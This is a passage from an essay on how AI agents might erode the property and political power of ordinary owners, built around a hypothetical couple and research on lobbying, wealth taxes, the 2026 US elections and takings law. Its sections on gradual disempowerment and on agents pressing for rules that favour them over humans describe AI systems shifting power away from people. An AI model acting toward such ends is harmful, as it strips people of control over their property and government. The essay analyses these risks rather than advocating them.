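*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) gives a much-quoted estimate that companies saved $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for an American tax break in 2004. This would overstate the effect of lobbying if Congress might have passed the tax break anyway.

Better evidence comes from events that change a lobbyist's connections and little else. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue immediately fell by 24%. Their expertise could not have disappeared so quickly, so clients must have been paying for the connection. This shows that clients valued access, but it doesn't show that access changed any laws.

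Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran an experiment on donors' access to Congress, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a randomly chosen subset that the people they would meet were donors. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when their office had been told this.

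Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimated that lobbying barely changed a proposal's chance of passing but still earned an average return of more than 130%. A small change can be profitable when the stakes are high. If a law is worth $1 billion to a company, spending $1 million to raise its chance of passing by 0.23 percentage points brings in $2.3 million on average. Kang's estimates rely on a model of how companies decide what to spend, so they are less reliable than the experiment.

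The value of connections also depends on how far a country limits its rulers. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Raymond Fisman studied how Indonesian share prices moved on rumours about President Suharto's health. The results implied that the best-connected companies would lose about a quarter of their value without him. Fisman and colleagues later studied companies with ties to the American vice-president Dick Cheney, including how their share prices reacted to his heart attacks, and estimated the value of those ties at zero.

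Other studies also found little benefit from political spending. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, in *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), compared companies whose favoured candidates narrowly won with companies whose candidates narrowly lost, and found no sign that backing a winner made a company more valuable. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues and found that the better-funded side won hardly more often than the other. On about 60% of the issues, nothing changed in four years, usually because someone was defending the existing law.

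Together, these studies suggest that money buys attention and slightly changes the odds. It probably matters most when the question is technical and there is no organised opposition. The couple should therefore worry more about a new deadline at the land registry than about a wealth tax, which newspapers would cover widely.

### Cheaper lobbying and rules that only agents can follow

AI could make many more of these small changes worth pursuing. A rule that costs each household 10 cents a year is worth $13 million a year to whoever benefits. If agents could draft such a rule, find it a sponsor and write the supporting evidence for a few thousand dollars, companies might seek thousands of them. A thousand of these rules would cost each household $100 a year, but no single rule would cost a household enough to be worth fighting.

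The couple's own agent could read every proposal almost for free, which would remove one of Stigler's obstacles. The other would remain, because a successful objection would save the couple only 10 cents, and they would save the same amount if someone else objected. Agents might overcome this too. If ten million of them each promised one cent on condition that the others did the same, they could raise $100,000 for a campaign. Whether AI strengthens or weakens capture may depend on how many ordinary owners have such agents, and on whether officials judge public comments by their arguments or by their number. Officials who relied on the number would be easy to mislead, as the millions of fake comments on the 2017 internet rule suggest.

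Agents could also make the rules too complex for people. US federal regulations already fill more than 180,000 pages. At two minutes a page, a person would need about three working years to read them, while an agent working 100 times as fast would need about 60 hours. If agents wrote rules for one another, the regulations could grow until no person could check how they affected her property. An owner would then have to trust an agent's summary, which would raise all the problems of hired agents again.

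Legislators and judges would also depend on agents. If their agents all came from a few companies, those companies' views could shape the law even if nobody lobbied. This wouldn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the industry would not have intended it, but owners could lose just as much. As a safeguard, legislatures could use agents from competing suppliers and refuse to pass any rule unless they could explain its effect on an ordinary owner in one page.

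### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Governments might also lose their reasons to care what ordinary owners think. Kulveit and five colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI rebelling. Governments have always needed people to work, fight, staff offices and pay taxes. European kings who wanted money and soldiers for their wars often had to grant parliaments and legal rights in exchange. If AI did the work, the fighting and the administration, a government would lose little when its citizens went on strike or emigrated.

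Each decision to replace people with AI might look sensible to whoever makes it, but the resulting losses of income and political influence could reinforce each other. People who earn less have less money to influence politics, and with less influence they find it harder to stop companies and governments from replacing them.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument about the incentives of powerful people. Since the industrial revolution, countries that educated their people and gave them some freedom have tended to grow richer and stronger than those that didn't, so even a ruler who cared only about power had reason to invest in people. If machines produced the wealth, the same ruler would invest in machines instead. Everyone else would then depend on the government's goodwill, though Drago and Laine don't conclude that people would starve,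 since a very rich government could support everyone cheaply.

Their title refers to the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison. It proposes taxing AI by the token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) and urges governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to look after their citizens.

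The paper exaggerates when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi and Omani citizens get free health care and many hold government jobs. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Economists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that oil did not generally harm democracy.

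Saudi Arabia shows how insecure large owners can be in a country whose government is funded by oil. In November 2017 the government detained hundreds of princes and businessmen in a luxury hotel in Riyadh, and it later announced that it had recovered more than $100 billion in settlements. Such governments can treat citizens generously, but property owners may have few means of resisting them. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so their record may understate the risk from AI.

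*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. Chip factories and power grids need stable institutions, and if those institutions decayed, AI progress might stall before governments could do without people.

The American government still depends on workers for most of its revenue. In the 2024 fiscal year, payroll taxes supplied about 35% of federal revenue, and individual income taxes, mostly on wages, supplied another 49%. If workers' share of revenue fell sharply while taxes on AI companies rose, citizens would be losing one of their main sources of influence over the government.

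### Voters and wealthy owners

People would still have the vote, and no country lets AI agents take part in elections. Votes have some influence even against money. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) examined 1,779 policy questions and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of them. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. But only about one person in eight lives in a liberal democracy, and a vote protects property only if the government obeys the result.

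Voters might also vote to take owners' property. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5% of household wealth, and many of them depend on wages. If wages disappeared, those households would have a strong reason to vote for redistribution.

The Columbus couple would not necessarily lose from a tax on owners. American wealth averages nearly $1.5 million per household, counting the holdings of nonprofits. If the government taxed all wealth, including the value of pensions, at 2% a year and divided the money equally among households, the couple would pay $20,000 on their $1 million and receive about $29,000. Passive owners with below-average wealth could gain from such a tax if it did not greatly reduce investment. But voters can choose a lower threshold or a higher rate, and a tax aimed at the rich can later be extended to other people. The federal income tax began in 1913 as a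 tax on a small minority and reached most workers during the Second World War.

Wealthy owners resist such taxes and have usually won. The number of rich countries with a general wealth tax fell from 12 in 1990 to four in 2017, according to the OECD. In November 2025, 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs.

The couple benefit when rich people defend property in general, but their interests diverge from those of rich people in disputes between owners. For example, the founder of an AI company might oppose a wealth tax and still support a rule that lets insiders dilute index funds' stakes.

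### What happened in the 2026 elections

Proposition 40, on California's ballot on 3 November 2026, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion. Its backers expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, reported that voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2% after opponents outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1.

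Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), legislators cannot override the ban, though voters could repeal it. The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028.

Governor Gavin Newsom, who argued that the tax was a bad deal for the state, and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed it, so billionaires' spending may not have decided the result. Nobody can tell from one vote how much the advertising mattered. It is clearer that voters distinguished between income and assets. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) notes that they accepted a tax on high incomes in the same election. That measure extended higher rates on incomes above $371,000. Washington State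 voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted an 8.4% rate on income above the same level.

This distinction would matter less in an economy run by agents. If wages shrank, most taxable income would come from dividends, rents and gains on shares, so an income tax would fall mainly on owners. California's ban on taxing assets would not prevent such a tax.

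The AI industry did worse than the billionaires. Its main campaign network, Leading the Future, runs super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Much of its money came from two venture capitalists and from OpenAI's president and his wife. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the industry's groups changed tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans the groups backed lost. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the South Carolina race was the only competitive one Leading the Future had entered.

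These defeats are weak evidence that money doesn't sway elections, because the industry's opponents outspent it. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs spent $27.9 million, while groups that favour AI safety or want to curb the industry's power spent $44.4 million. The side with more money won here, as it did in California. But money may have made no difference to either result, since Democrats won almost everywhere and the groups could choose which candidates to support.

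The local votes are more informative. The industry lost 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres that Gage counts. Observers disagree about how much AI mattered in national races. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres helped Democrats win, and in an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The local results show that voters could still overrule a rich industry on a question they cared about, while people still did most of the work.

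In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes what he considers a federal licensing system for advanced models in all but name. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. A government captured by the industry would have been unlikely to force a leading AI company to withdraw its models.

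It is less reassuring about limits on the government itself. The president's executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, and by October officials had not published the framework they were using, so outsiders could not check which models it covered or apply Carpenter and Moss's test to it. A government that can withdraw a company's main products in a day can also hurt its shareholders, and Acemoglu and Johnson's work suggests that rulers without limits are the greatest threat to owners.

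### Public stakes in AI companies

Some American politicians want the public to own part of the AI industry. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales pay a one-time tax in shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the tax would give the government half of each company. A seven-member board would vote the shares, and Sanders estimated that each person would get about $1,000 a year at first.

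A dilution rule like this would cost the couple $20,000 if the affected companies made up a tenth of their fund. But the couple would also receive $2,000 a year. Over 20 years, discounted at 5%, those payments are worth about $25,000, so the couple would gain about $5,000 overall.

The payments may never be made. Paying 340 million people $1,000 each would cost $340 billion a year. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Since the government would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $680 billion in dividends, slightly more than all S&P 500 companies paid in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

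The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but the idea of public stakes has support elsewhere. President Trump said in June that he would discuss government stakes with AI companies. In July, Moon (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was proposing that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to public funds (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...*).

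A public stake could also make capture more likely. A government that collects dividends from AI companies gains when they charge more or face less competition. Sanders wants the public's shares to carry votes so that the board can block harmful decisions, but the president would appoint that board, and the couple could not dismiss its members either.

### Active users and passive holders

Agents that wanted the law to favour them over passive human owners could find support in American history. *How the Gentry Won*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that until the 1970s American property law tended to favour people who would build on land, sell it or put it to a new use. English law did more to protect families who already held land.

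Under an 1841 law, settlers who occupied surveyed public land could buy 160 acres for $1.25 an acre before anyone else could bid. From 1862, they could get it for free if they lived there for five years and improved it. Lawmakers were rewarding the kinds of use they valued, and the article acknowledges that this policy helped the government take the land from Native Americans, who were using it too.

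Courts applied similar thinking when railways needed land. Under the benefit-offset rule, they reduced an owner's compensation by the amount the railway added to the value of her remaining land. Some farmers received one dollar. English law did not allow this deduction, and large landowners in England extracted so much money from railway companies that the network grew more slowly and at greater cost.

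Under the rule, the state could take half of the couple's $70,000 plot for a power line, and the boom that followed could double the value of the other half. They would receive almost nothing, because their remaining land would now be worth $70,000. They would be no poorer in dollars, but a neighbour who kept all of a similar plot would have land worth $140,000.

The Supreme Court took a related view in the Charles River Bridge case of 1837. Massachusetts had chartered a company to run a toll bridge and later let another company build one nearby. The first company argued that its charter ruled out a rival bridge. The court disagreed, reasoning that old turnpike companies could otherwise block railways and canals. The owners kept their title to the bridge but had no claim to the income they lost.

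The article argues that in the 1970s and 1980s the law shifted in favour of people who already owned property. Cities tightened zoning, making it easier for residents to stop new building. In 1978 Californians passed Proposition 13, which limits property tax to about 1% of a home's assessed value and caps increases in that value at 2% a year until the home is sold. At that rate, the assessment can rise by only 81% over 30 years, even if the land becomes 67 times as valuable. Such a rule would protect the couple from most of the danger of a tax that rose with land prices.

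According to the article, the reversal was a mistake that slowed growth and increased inequality. It is more encouraging for slow owners facing fast agents, because it shows that millions of small owners with votes can defeat developers who would use the land more profitably. But zoning also makes homes more expensive for young people, some of whom now campaign to loosen the rules. Agents that wanted land would therefore have human allies with a reasonable complaint.

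A return to the older approach would be hard to recognise as expropriation. Legislators could shorten the time an occupier needs to gain title, tax idle land more heavily or let companies force a sale if they can show a better use for the property. Each change would have precedents and some economic merit. But almost everything people own would look idle if "use" came to mean work at an agent's pace.

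### What a constitution can prevent

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at the market price, which would protect the couple's purchasing power but not their control. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private development because it might help the local economy. The couple have more protection in Ohio, where the state supreme court ruled a year later that economic benefit alone does not justify a taking.

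Compensation rules give much less protection against taxes and regulations. The government owes nothing for a rule that only lowers a property's value, unless a court decides that the rule goes too far. Courts have hardly ever treated a general tax as a taking, however high. Sanders calls his levy a tax, but its opponents could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. No court has decided whether making an AI company hand over shares would be a tax or a taking.

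A federal wealth tax faces another obstacle because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. If a wealth tax counted as direct, people in a state with half the average wealth per person would pay twice the average rate, which would make the tax almost impossible to defend. State governments don't face this rule, which is one reason the main fight took place in California.

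Amending the US Constitution requires two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so 13 states can block an amendment, and the 13 smallest have less than 5% of the population. Few legal protections anywhere are harder to remove, although other countries have removed constitutional promises by amendment, as India did with the payments it had guaranteed to its princes. Judges can also reinterpret a clause without an amendment, and a ruling helps owners only if the executive obeys it.

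Legislatures could require two votes, a year apart, on any law that weakens existing property rights. The delay would give owners time to notice the change and organise, and an election might fall between the votes. But it would also slow the repeal of bad rules that favoured agents. Agents with a speed ratio of 100 could also put a century of human-pace work into winning the second vote during that year.
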